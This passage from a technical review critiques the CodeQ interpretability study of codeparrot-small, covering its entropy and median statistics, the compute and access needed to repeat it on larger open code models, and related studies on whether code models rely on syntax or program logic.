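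Entropy is also unaffected by which tokens each group contains, because it depends only on the groups' total probabilities. Eight equally likely tokens have an entropy of three bits. If one group holds `if`, `else`, `for` and `while` and the other holds four punctuation marks, the entropy falls to one bit, a reduction of 67%. It also falls to one bit if one group holds `if`, `for`, a comma and a colon and the other holds the remaining four tokens, although this grouping makes no sense to a programmer. If Khati and colleagues had shuffled the tokens among their categories while keeping each category's total frequency the same, they would have found the same reduction.

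The reported values are also hard to reconcile with the number of categories. Khati and colleagues report 9.74 bits for the first prompt set and up to 9.98 for the others. A distribution over 30 categories has an entropy of at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, which it reaches only if all 30 are equally common. The category counts printed for the first set give about 3.0 bits.

Three of the four reported values are too high to be entropies of pairs of source and target categories, since 900 pairs allow at most 9.8 bits. In the first set, the printed counts lower that limit to about 7.9 bits, 3.0 for the source plus at most 4.9 for the target. The token-level values, between 18.18 and 20.89 bits, are also too high if the outcomes are vocabulary items, because a vocabulary of GPT-2's size (about 50,000 tokens) allows at most 15.6 bits. If each occurrence of a token counted as a separate outcome, the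 token-level entropy would mostly reflect the amount of text.

These calculations use the printed figures and do not rerun the analysis. The notebooks in the study's online appendix may contain a definition that explains the numbers.

The sixfold rise in median probability from tokens to categories is also questionable. Khati and colleagues define a category's value as the median over all its tokens, but sorting numbers into groups doesn't make them larger. In the printed table, categories with medians above 0.047 hold more than 99% of the rationale tokens. The median of all those tokens together must therefore be about 0.047 or higher, but the reported token-level medians are mostly below 0.012. The token and category medians must come from different sets of numbers, so the rise is not evidence that grouping amplifies a signal.

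### The precedent for using small models

Khati and colleagues cite *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) to show that interpretability researchers commonly study fundamental behaviour in established models. That paper does justify some conclusions about larger models, but its design is very different from theirs.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of language models to measure how much a model can memorise. For the basic measurement, they used GPT-2's architecture with one to eight layers and 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained each model on sequences of random tokens and repeated each run with five random seeds. Random tokens contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

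The information in such data can be calculated exactly. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. The amount the model has memorised is this figure minus the number of bits needed to encode the sequence with the trained model's help. As the datasets grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, which was roughly proportional to its size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

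They then fitted a formula to the results of their experiments on ordinary text. Given a model's capacity and the size of its dataset, the formula predicts how well one can tell whether a text was in the training data. They measured this with an F1 score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To test the formula on much larger models, they chose dataset sizes that it predicted would produce particular scores, and trained models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of those sizes.

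| Predicted score | Observed, 125 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The formula worked well at both ends but less well in the middle, where it was off by nine points for the smaller model. Still, Morris and colleagues could find that error only because they had made a prediction that results from a new model could contradict.

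A trend like this one can also hold in another model family but at a different rate. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar capacity measurement on a different family of small transformers, using random labels, six model widths and two seeds per setting. Capacity again grew roughly in proportion to size, but at 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. The setups differ, so both numbers may be correct.

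Morris and colleagues set a good precedent for using small models, but they had a reason to extrapolate that the CodeQ study lacks. They measured the same quantity at many sizes within one family, repeated the runs with different seeds, and tested a fitted formula on a model nearly 80 times as large as the largest in their capacity experiments. Khati and colleagues have only two sizes, with a different task at each. Even if the two results were comparable, they could not show whether there is a trend, because a straight line fits any two points.

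### What a larger model would change

If CodeQ produced the same ranking of categories on an open-weight code model with 7 billion parameters, that would count against the idea that the ranking appears only in models too weak to follow a program's logic. It would also show that the fine-tuning and the search are feasible at that size. A different ranking would be more informative, because the make-up of the code already makes similar counts likely across models.

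Either result would still come from a single additional model. The 1.5-billion-parameter CodeParrot would allow a cleaner comparison than a model from another family, but it would be a weak test of new abilities because it performs little better than codeparrot-small. Researchers would need several training runs at each size to separate the effects of size from chance.

The measurement problems would be just as serious in the larger model. Raw counts would still favour common tokens, the categories would still mix syntax with logic, the explanation would still be of a fine-tuned copy, and entropy would still fall. Solving these problems doesn't require a larger model. It makes sense to compare the rationales with random ones, shuffle the categories and add more prompts on codeparrot-small first, where reruns take little compute.

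## The access and computing power a larger model requires

Khati and colleagues chose small models because of the access and computation that CodeQ requires. It needs white-box access, which means being able to read a model's weights and internal activations and to change or retrain the model. This access is much less of an obstacle now that anyone can download models more than a thousand times the size of codeparrot-small, but the computation required still grows with the number of parameters.

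### What each step needs from the model

Researchers can have four levels of access to a language model:

- Text only: they send a prompt and read the reply.
- Output probabilities: they also see how probable the model considers possible next tokens.
- Weights: they can run the model themselves, read its hidden states and fine-tune it.
- Weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints: they can also check what the model learned from and how it changed during training.

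The steps of a CodeQ study need different levels.

| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Generating code to explain | Text only |
| Searching for rationales | Output probabilities for any token, from any partial input |
| Making the model compatible | Weights |
| Fine-tuning on the model's original training data | Weights and training data |
| Sorting tokens into categories and combining the results | None, once the rationales exist |

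Greedy rationalisation uses only output probabilities, but it needs the probability of one particular token, even when that token is unlikely. In the worked example, `else` had a probability of only 0.02 when the search began. If the provider of a closed model reports only the few most likely tokens, `else` may be missing from the list, and the search can't identify which addition raises its probability most. The search also has to leave gaps in the input while keeping every remaining token at its original position, and a service that accepts only ordinary text would close those gaps.

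Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. A provider's fine-tuning service for a closed model would work only if it also let customers hide tokens during training. Researchers could run the search without fine-tuning, but the resulting rationales would be less reliable.

Closed weights have limited other research on code models too. In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) investigated whether four models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, detect security flaws in C and C++ code by using the statements that cause them. They wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would be interesting to study, but that they could not apply interpretability tools to closed models or analyse their attention in detail. Most of their methods require weights, because attention analysis reads values from inside the model and three of their four attribution tools work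 backwards through the network from the output to the input. The fourth, SHAP, has a general form that needs only outputs, so closed weights were less of a barrier to using it.

Researchers can use CodeQ on a model whose weights are public but whose training data isn't, though the results are harder to interpret. They have to fine-tune the model on other code with parts hidden, and it will adapt to that code as well as to the gaps. To see how much of the change comes from each, they could fine-tune a second copy on the same code with nothing hidden, then compare both copies with the original on complete inputs. Public training data would also let them check whether the model had already seen a prompt, which they need to know to test whether memorisation affects its rationales.

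### The open models now available

Many of the larger open models that Khati and colleagues expected to become available already existed when their paper appeared in April 2026. The research institute Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Closed | 126.0 |
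| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | July 2025 | Open | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | Open | 146.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 |

The methods that Steenhoek and colleagues used still can't be applied to GPT-4 because it is closed, but several open models now score far above it. Researchers could use these models to test whether codeparrot-small's apparent bias toward shallow syntax is only a weakness of small models.

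Outside researchers cannot examine the newest closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed these by an average of four months since January 2026, or about eight points on the index. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It also varies by skill. For cyber capabilities, an October 2026 data insight listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open model.

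These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects objects that such indices test coding in a simple setup rather than in the tools that developers now train their models to use. But even a lag of eight months would leave open models well ahead of GPT-4, so the exact figure matters little for this purpose.

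Large open models can differ from codeparrot-small in architecture as well as size. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many alternative MLPs (the experts) and sends each token to a few of them. It therefore uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Moonshot released it in July 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B is more manageable, with about 31 billion parameters. Epoch AI lists its weights as open with restrictions on use, so researchers who wanted to publish a fine-tuned copy, as Semeru Lab did with codeparrot-small, would need to check whether the terms allow it.

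The version of Qwen3-235B-A22B in the table is also a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its code may therefore follow thousands of tokens of reasoning in plain English. A rationale for a line of code could point mainly to the plan the model had just written, which a Python parser would have no category for. A model that has only been pretrained would be a cleaner comparison with codeparrot-small.

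### What the search costs

Khati and colleagues chose greedy rationalisation partly because they considered the alternatives too computationally demanding. Their example is KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that removes many combinations of tokens from the input and estimates each token's influence from the resulting changes in the output. They estimate that it needs about 2p + 2,048 model evaluations for a context of p tokens, or 3,048 when p is 500.

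Greedy search actually needs more evaluations than that, unless the rationale is very short. To find 20 tokens among 500, it tries 500 candidates in the first step, 499 in the second and so on:

500 + 499 + … + 481 = 9,810

With 500 context tokens, it needs fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP only for rationales of up to six tokens. Its advantage is that each evaluation can be much smaller. In the first step every input contains one token, in the second two, and in the last 20, so the total number of tokens the model processes is

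1 × 500 + 2 × 499 + … + 20 × 481 = 102,340

If KernelSHAP replaces removed tokens with a placeholder, it processes about 1.5 million tokens, because every input keeps its full length of 500. Greedy search processes fewer tokens than KernelSHAP until rationales exceed about 80 tokens.

This advantage depends on how researchers program the search. If they also keep inputs at full length and mask the unused tokens, greedy search processes 4.9 million tokens, over three times as many as KernelSHAP. Vafa and colleagues describe an efficient version that gives the model only the candidate tokens, and report that it took 0.30 seconds, compared with 1.22 for the slower version. Khati and colleagues say they did not modify the greedy algorithm, but they do not say which version they ran.

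A common approximation converts tokens into computing time. Running a dense model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The estimates below assume the efficient version, 500 context tokens, 20-token rationales and 12,000 generated sequences of 100 tokens each. They also assume a graphics processor (GPU) that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Only the number of sequences comes from the CodeQ study.

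For codeparrot-small, one rationale then takes 2.25 × 10¹³ operations, and all 1.2 million rationales take about 38 GPU-hours. A dense model with 32 billion parameters, roughly the size of Gemma 4 31B, would take about 10,900 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, the rationales would cost about $76 for the small model and $22,000 for the large one.

These estimates could easily be several times too low. The category counts that Khati and colleagues report for their first prompt set add up to about 608,000 rationale tokens per trial, or roughly 6,000 per generated sequence. The assumptions above allow for only 2,000 (100 predictions with 20 tokens each). Some tokens may count towards more than one category, which would explain part of the difference. If the sequences were three times as long, the computation required would triple. If the rationales were three times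 as long, it would rise about eightfold, because longer rationales require both more steps and longer inputs at each step.

A GPU may also process short inputs less efficiently than the formula implies. Vafa and colleagues measured a fourfold saving from the efficient version, whereas the formula gives a 48-fold saving for a 500-token context. Their measurement is a reason not to count on the full saving, although it doesn't carry over directly to contexts of that length.

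Longer contexts also require more computing power. A reasoning model could easily produce 10,000 tokens of context, and the search would then process about 20 times as many tokens for a rationale of the same length.

Training, by comparison, takes about six operations per parameter per token. Hugging Face reports that codeparrot-small trained on about 29 billion tokens, so explaining 12,000 of its outputs takes about 1.4 times as much computation as training it did. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose training Epoch AI estimates at 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the same analysis would take roughly a thousandth of the training computation. That is negligible for the company that built the model, but about 7,500 GPU-hours is a lot of computing time for a university group.

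Running each prompt once instead of 30 times would avoid most of this expense, cutting the estimate for the 32-billion-parameter model from 10,900 GPU-hours to about 364 with little loss of precision. In the earlier invented example separating variation between models, prompts and trials, going from 30 trials to one raises the standard error from 10.2 to 10.3 percentage points for a claim about models in general, and from 2.0 to 2.5 for a claim about a single model. Researchers with the budget for 30 trials would learn more by using 30 times as many prompts or by spending the money on several models.

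### Memory and fine-tuning

Memory is a separate constraint, because a model has to fit on the available GPUs before anything can run. Storing the weights in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes per parameter. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the training algorithm that Khati and colleagues used for codeparrot-small, takes about 16:

- two bytes for the weight itself
- two for its gradient, which indicates how to change the weight
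- four for a more precise copy of the weight
- eight for two running averages that Adam keeps

Training a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 512 gigabytes of memory, not counting activations. That would fill more than six 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Low-rank adapters reduce this considerably. They leave the original weights frozen and add a small trainable correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

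W′ = W + BA

Here W is the original matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Only the numbers in B and A need gradients and running averages. If the adapters amount to 1% of the model's parameters, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 69 gigabytes of memory, plus activations.

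The table combines the estimates for memory and search time.

| | codeparrot-small | CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | Dense model, 32 billion | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 30 trials (GPU-hours) | 38 | 512 | 10,900 | 7,500 |
| Search, one trial (GPU-hours) | 1.3 | 17 | 364 | 250 |
| Memory for the weights (GB) | 0.2 | 3 | 64 | 470 |
| Memory for full fine-tuning (GB) | 1.8 | 24 | 512 | 3,760 |
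| Memory for fine-tuning with adapters (GB) | 0.2 | 3.2 | 69 | 508 |

Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, needs less search time than the dense model but over seven times as much memory. It computes with only some of its parameters for each token, but all of them must be in memory because any expert may be needed next. This design could also complicate the results, because a token's hidden state determines which experts process it, and that state changes when most of the context is missing. The model might then make the same prediction from the rationale as from the full input, but with different experts.

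Fine-tuning takes time as well as memory. Vafa and colleagues needed 62,500 steps and 15 hours on one GPU to make GPT-2 Large compatible. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 620 GPU-hours, which is much less than a search with 30 trials takes but more than a search with one. Skipping fine-tuning would probably increase the total computation, because GPT-2 Large's rationales were nearly twice as long without it, which more than triples the computation for each search.

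It is not yet known whether adapters can make a model compatible. A pretrained model already contains much information about which tokens tend to occur together, so it may need only a small correction to handle missing tokens. But the correct prediction is different for every pattern of missing tokens, and a small correction may not be able to approximate all of them.

Researchers could test whether adapters work as well as full fine-tuning on the toy language from Vafa and colleagues, in which the final symbol is the more common of 17 binary digits. The test would be easy to score because the correct probabilities for any partial input are simple to calculate. For example, if a model sees five digits, all of them 1, and the other twelve are hidden, the final symbol should be 1 with a probability of 0.93. Researchers could train a small model normally on complete strings, fine-tune one copy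 fully and another with adapters, and compare both copies' predictions with the exact probabilities. They could then repeat the comparison on codeparrot-small, using Semeru Lab's fully fine-tuned copy as the reference. Adapters also have the advantage that researchers can switch them off to recover the original model exactly.

### The larger CodeParrot model as a first test

The 1.5-billion-parameter CodeParrot is the larger model on which repeating the study would take the fewest resources. According to Hugging Face's *CodeParrot* model card, it shares codeparrot-small's GPT-2 design, cleaned Python dataset and 1,024-token limit. The same prompts would therefore fit, and researchers could fine-tune both models on their original training data. Hugging Face trained the larger model further after its first release, so there are two versions of it.

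| | codeparrot-small | CodeParrot 1.0 | CodeParrot 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 29 billion | 26 billion | 41 billion |
| Training steps | 150,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Sequences per step | 192 | 512 | 512 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 3.80% | 3.58% | 3.99% |
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 12.78% | 14.96% | 17.88% |

Version 1.0 is better for isolating the effect of size, since it was trained on nearly as much text as codeparrot-small. Version 1.1 is better at programming, but it had about 40% more training than the small model, so a difference in its rationales could come from its size or the extra training. Version 1.0 still differs from the small model in more than size, because its training used larger batches and a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

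The older version may still be available. The file history of Hugging Face's *codeparrot* repository contains 35 commits, or saved states, some with labels such as "step 50000" and "step 450000". Training took only 80,000 steps in total, so the second label probably counts the 16 smaller batches that made up each step. That would place it at about 28,000 steps, near the end of the additional 30,000 that produced version 1.1. If the earlier weights can still be downloaded, researchers could also compare several stages of training within one model and see whether its rationales change as its performance improves.

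By the estimates above, the search on either version would take about 17 GPU-hours with one trial per prompt. Fine-tuning would add about 29 GPU-hours, an estimate scaled up from GPT-2 Large. It would need 24 gigabytes of memory plus room for activations, which should fit on a single large GPU. Even if the search took eight times as long, the whole test would take under 200 GPU-hours and cost around $330 at the assumed price.

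## Whether larger code models show the same patterns

The CodeQ results suggest that codeparrot-small's predictions depend more on syntax than on program logic, and that they depend on different tokens from the ones programmers consider important. Both patterns might also hold for larger models. Several research groups have looked for similar patterns in models ranging from 110 million parameters to GPT-4. They didn't measure the same things as CodeQ, so their results can support or weaken the general claims but can't confirm CodeQ's numbers.

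### Confidence in different kinds of syntax

Some of the researchers behind CodeQ had already compared models of different sizes with an earlier method. Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations*, introduced ASTrust, which estimates how confidently a model predicts each kind of syntax. It works in four steps:

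1. The model processes existing Python code, and ASTrust records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.
2. ASTrust assigns every token to a node of the syntax tree, much as CodeQ does.
3. It combines the probabilities of the tokens under each node into one score.
4. It groups the nodes into ten categories, such as decisions, iterations, exceptions and operators, and averages each category over many pieces of code.

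The ASTrust paper formally defines the score for a piece of code as the median of its token probabilities, but one of its examples uses the mean. In that example, the tokens of a parameter list have probabilities of 0.07, 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10, and the list scores 0.23, whereas the median would be 0.10. *Protocode* (2025), which reuses the ASTrust categories, also takes the mean. Anyone comparing scores between papers therefore has to check which measure each one used.

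ASTrust measures how well a model predicts the tokens in a category, while CodeQ measures how often the model uses those tokens to predict something else. The colon after an `if` condition is easy to predict because Python requires it, but the model may not use the colon when it writes the next line. A high ASTrust score for syntax therefore wouldn't show that a model relies on syntax. GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters has an overall ASTrust score of 0.48 but scores 0.74 for iterations (loops). Even a small model trained mainly on natural language can predict loop tokens well, which is compatible with CodeQ's finding that loops rarely appear in codeparrot-small's rationales.

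The study covers twelve open decoder-only models, including both CodeParrot models. Eleven of them form five groups in which researchers can compare sizes:

| Models | Main training data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | Natural language | 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion |
| CodeGen-nl | Natural language | 350 million, 2 billion |
| CodeGen-multi | Several programming languages | 350 million, 2 billion |
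| CodeGen-mono | Python, added to the above | 350 million, 2 billion |
| CodeParrot | Python | 110 million, 1.5 billion |

This design is much better for studying size than comparing codeparrot-small with BART-large, because the models in each row have similar architectures and training data. Memorisation should also have little influence on the scores, because the models' training data end in 2021 and the test code comes from commits made between January 2022 and January 2023.

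If the ten categories came in the same order at both ends of every row, that would support a modest claim that findings transfer to models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Some of that agreement would be due to Python itself, though, because some tokens are easy to predict for any model that has seen enough code. The size of the improvement in each category would be more informative than the order, and it helps to measure it by how much the probability given to wrong tokens falls. That probability halves both when a category rises from 0.48 to 0.74 and when one rises from 0.74 to 0.87, although the first gain is twice as large in absolute terms.

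The scores also depend on calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Palacio and colleagues cite evidence that models are well calibrated for code completion, but *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists the dependence on calibration as a limitation of such methods. If a larger model were more confident, its ASTrust scores would rise even if it predicted no more tokens correctly.

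### Extra layers and the prediction of brackets

*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023), an older paper from the same group, introduced do-code, a method for checking whether apparent influences on a code model are real. It corrects for confounders, which are factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome.

Suppose a model predicts buggy code less well than corrected code. The bugs may be to blame, but buggy methods may also be longer, and long methods may be harder to predict. To separate the two, do-code compares buggy and corrected methods of similar length and then averages over all lengths:

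P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y | t, z) × P(z)

Here T is the supposed cause, Y the outcome and z the confounder. An ordinary comparison would weight by P(z | t), the distribution of lengths within buggy or corrected code, so differences in length would still affect the result. In an invented example, the model's average error is 1 on short methods and 2 on long ones, whether or not they contain bugs. If 80% of the buggy methods and 20% of the corrected ones are long, the average errors are 1.8 and 1.2. Adjusting for length reduces this 0.6 difference to zero.

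The researchers trained several models on the same Java methods, including versions of GPT-2 with 6, 12 and 24 layers. The number of layers had a correlation of 0.725 with better prediction of "block" tokens such as brackets and semicolons. But the estimated causal effect was only 0.018, and the researchers concluded that confounding explained most of the correlation.

That conclusion probably doesn't follow, because the two numbers are on different scales. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 whatever the units, while a causal effect from a linear regression normally gives the change in the outcome for each added layer. If that is the case here, going from 6 to 24 layers would raise the probability of a block token by 18 × 0.018, or about 0.32, a large improvement. Even without confounding, the two numbers would match if the three models contributed equal amounts of data and the probabilities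 had a standard deviation of about 0.19. Method length also seems unlikely to be a confounder, since it doesn't influence how many layers the researchers gave a model.

The abstract reports that all the models except CodeBERT learn to predict block tokens with less confounding than other parts of the language. This gives limited support to CodeQ's claim about shallow syntax. In the experiment on layers, the researchers could estimate a causal effect for only two of ten categories, block tokens and a mixed group of leftovers. Their linear model did not work for the other eight, which included loops and conditionals. The plain correlations also don't suggest that extra layers help mainly with brackets. The correlation for conditionals was 0.682, almost as high as for block tokens, although it was 0.275 for loops.

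### Agreement with programmers in models up to GPT-4

The disagreement between models and programmers has been easier to study in large models because some ways of measuring it need only a model's output. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared six models with programmers on 1,138 Python tasks. The models include the 1.5-billion-parameter CodeParrot but not codeparrot-small.

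Two programmers marked the words they considered essential in the English description of each task. A description had 29.6 words on average, and they marked about seven. The researchers then used twelve methods to estimate which words mattered to each model. These fall into three groups:

- Perturbation methods change the description and measure how the output changes. One of them, BERT masking, replaces each word in turn with a word suggested by the language model BERT, has the model write the program again, and measures how much the text of the program has changed. SHAP removes combinations of words instead.
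- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in the vector for each word.
- Attention methods add up the weights of the attention heads, for example in the last layer.

They expressed agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. The table shows each model's value, based on its ten most important tokens, and the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt.

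| Model | Tasks solved | BERT masking | SHAP | Gradients | Last-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder, 1.3 billion | 15.2% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | 3.6% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| CodeGen, 2.7 billion | 23.7% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| PolyCoder, 2.7 billion | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
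| GPT-4 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.20 | – | – |

(The gradient and attention columns show the variants that the researchers calculated while the model was writing code. GPT-4 has no values there because its weights are closed.)

No method finds close agreement between any model and the programmers. The highest alpha in the study is 0.48, for CodeParrot with another variant of last-layer attention. The two programmers agreed with each other much more. Their Cohen's kappa, a different statistic that also corrects for chance, was 0.73 on most of the tasks. These results suggest that CodeQ's second finding holds for larger models in its weakest form, which is that models and programmers differ over which words matter.

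The models still do better than chance. A word picked at random would be essential about 24% of the time (7 out of 29.6). Among the five tokens that BERT masking ranked most important, 49% to 52% belonged to essential words for the five open models, and 33% for GPT-4.

How agreement with programmers changes with model size depends on the method. GPT-4 agrees least under BERT masking but most under SHAP, where the results show no clear trend with size. Kou and colleagues mainly discuss the BERT masking result and suggest that very large models may have developed a different strategy from programmers. But GPT-4 may just be guessing a replaced word from the rest of the description, or it may word the same solution differently each time, which would make unimportant words look important.

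Agreement with programmers also doesn't seem to be a sign of ability. CodeParrot solved the fewest tasks but agreed most with the programmers on three of the four methods in the table. If a larger model agreed less with programmers than codeparrot-small does, researchers couldn't infer that it was worse at programming or relied more on superficial cues.

A high rating for an explanation evidently doesn't show that the model uses the same words as a programmer would. In one survey, 22 students rated how well several explanations of CodeGen's output matched their own focus. They gave SHAP 5.13 out of 7 and gradients 4.59, although SHAP agreed less with the marked words on CodeGen (0.17, against 0.31 for gradients). CodeQ's survey also found fairly favourable opinions despite low measured overlap.

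One result suggests that size matters. Kou and colleagues examined 211 incorrect programs by hand to see whether the mistakes came from how the model had treated particular words, for example by ignoring "zero or more" in the description of a pattern. This explained 54 of CodeGen's 172 mistakes (31%), but only 3 of GPT-4's 39 (8%). A method that explains a small model's mistakes may be less useful on a larger one, even if both models treat words differently from programmers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4 fails on harder tasks and the BERT masking estimates may be less reliable for it.

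### Where programmers look when they summarise code

*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) compared the code that influenced models' summaries with the code that programmers looked at. Twenty-seven programmers read Java methods and wrote short summaries while a device tracked their gaze. The researchers used SHAP to estimate which tokens mattered when models summarised the same 68 methods. They tested StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters), Code Llama (7 billion), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 with two kinds of prompt, and NeuralCodeSum (an early transformer built for this task), but not CodeParrot.

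For each method, the researchers ranked the tokens by how long programmers looked at them and by how much they mattered to a model, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. For any given model, the correlation was statistically significant in at most 22% of the methods. Even the significant correlations were often around 0.5 in one method and −0.5 in another, so there was no consistent relationship. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 examples of human summaries. This made its summaries more like those of programmers, but it didn't make the tokens it relied on more like the ones programmers looked at.

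The models agreed with one another much more than with people. The correlation between two models was significant in about 85% of the methods and averaged between 0.55 and 0.76 in those methods. Even NeuralCodeSum, which wrote the worst summaries, had an average correlation of 0.55 with GPT-4. This is fairly good evidence that models of very different sizes and abilities rely on similar parts of a program, at least when summarizing it. Some of the agreement may come from SHAP, though, because it removes tokens in the same way for every model, and removing some tokens may disrupt any model.

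These results can't show whether larger models prefer syntax to logic, because Li and colleagues left brackets, semicolons and similar tokens out of their analysis, the same tokens that CodeQ found so often. They found that models relied more than programmers did on comments, return values, literals and assignments, and less on method calls.

The studies of agreement with programmers are hard to combine because they compared different things. CodeQ compared tokens in unfinished code, Kou and colleagues compared words in English descriptions, and Li and colleagues compared tokens in finished code with eye movements. An overlap of 0.074, an alpha of 0.28 and a correlation of −0.11 can't be placed on one scale to see whether agreement rises or falls with model size. Agreement can also vary with the task. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which CodeGen's attention did resemble programmers'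 gaze when both answered questions about code.

### Changing the logic of a program

A more direct way to find out whether a model follows a program's logic is to change that logic and check whether the model responds correctly. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models this way in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, including three sizes each of Llama 2 and Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code.

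They took programming problems with known solutions and rewrote each solution so that it still worked. They then cut off the end of both versions and had the model complete them. The rewrites included:

- renaming variables to random strings
- swapping two statements whose order doesn't matter
- reversing an `if` condition and exchanging the two branches
- giving a variable a new name from the second time it receives a value, which the researchers call breaking a definition-use chain

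The mutation effect for one problem is 1 if the model passes the tests with one version and fails with the other, and 0 if the result is the same. The average over all problems shows how sensitive the model is to a change that shouldn't matter. The researchers left out problems that the model failed in both versions. These are the averages on CodeContests, the harder of their two sets of problems, in percent:

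| Model | Solved without changes | Variables renamed | Statements swapped | Condition reversed | Chain broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 24.8 | 29.1 | 13.2 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 29.5 | 23.8 | 9.3 | 29.5 | 24.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 40.2 | 17.2 | 9.1 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 38.7 | 22.2 | 9.2 | 27.0 | 20.2 |
| Code Llama, 13 billion | 40.7 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
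| Code Llama, 34 billion | 49.6 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 26.6 |

Hooda and colleagues conclude that understanding seems to improve with size. This is clearly true for renamed variables, where the effect falls steadily in both families, but not for reversed conditions in this table. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved far more problems than the 7-billion-parameter version but was almost as sensitive to a reversed condition. Code Llama's sensitivity rose slightly with size, although the rise may be chance. If, for example, 400 problems remained after the exclusions, an effect of 30% would have a standard error of 2.3 points. On the easier problems, the effect fell from 25.2% to 20.8% for Llama 2 and hardly changed for Code Llama.

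A larger model can depend less on variable names without getting better at handling conditions. The claim that models "rely on shallow cues" may therefore hold at every size for some cues but become less true of others as models grow. This is a reason to test the categories in CodeQ separately instead of merging them into syntax and logic.

The same results are also evidence against a strong version of the claim. The researchers cut the programs off directly after the `if` condition. A model that ignored the condition would write the same branch in both versions, and one of the two programs would nearly always be wrong, giving a mutation effect close to 100%. The effects for reversed conditions were between 16% and 33% across all ten models and both sets of problems, so the models must have used the condition in most of the problems they could solve.

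Familiarity may partly explain the failures. In StarCoder's training data, `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Changing `>` to `<=` reduced the share of correct programs by 16.9 percentage points, while the opposite change reduced it by only 1.5 points. The pattern was similar for `==` and `!=`, and for `<` and `>=`. This suggests StarCoder can follow a condition but does so less reliably when it is written in a less common way.

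### Swapping the names of two functions

An experiment from 2023 produced a more extreme failure. Python lets programmers reassign the names of its built-in functions, and Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether models notice. One of their examples begins like this:

```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
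```

Normally `len` returns the length of a list and `print` displays something. The first line swaps the two names, so the body of the function should be `len(print(x))`. If `x` is the list `[4, 7, 9]`, `print(x)` now returns 3, and `len(3)` displays it.

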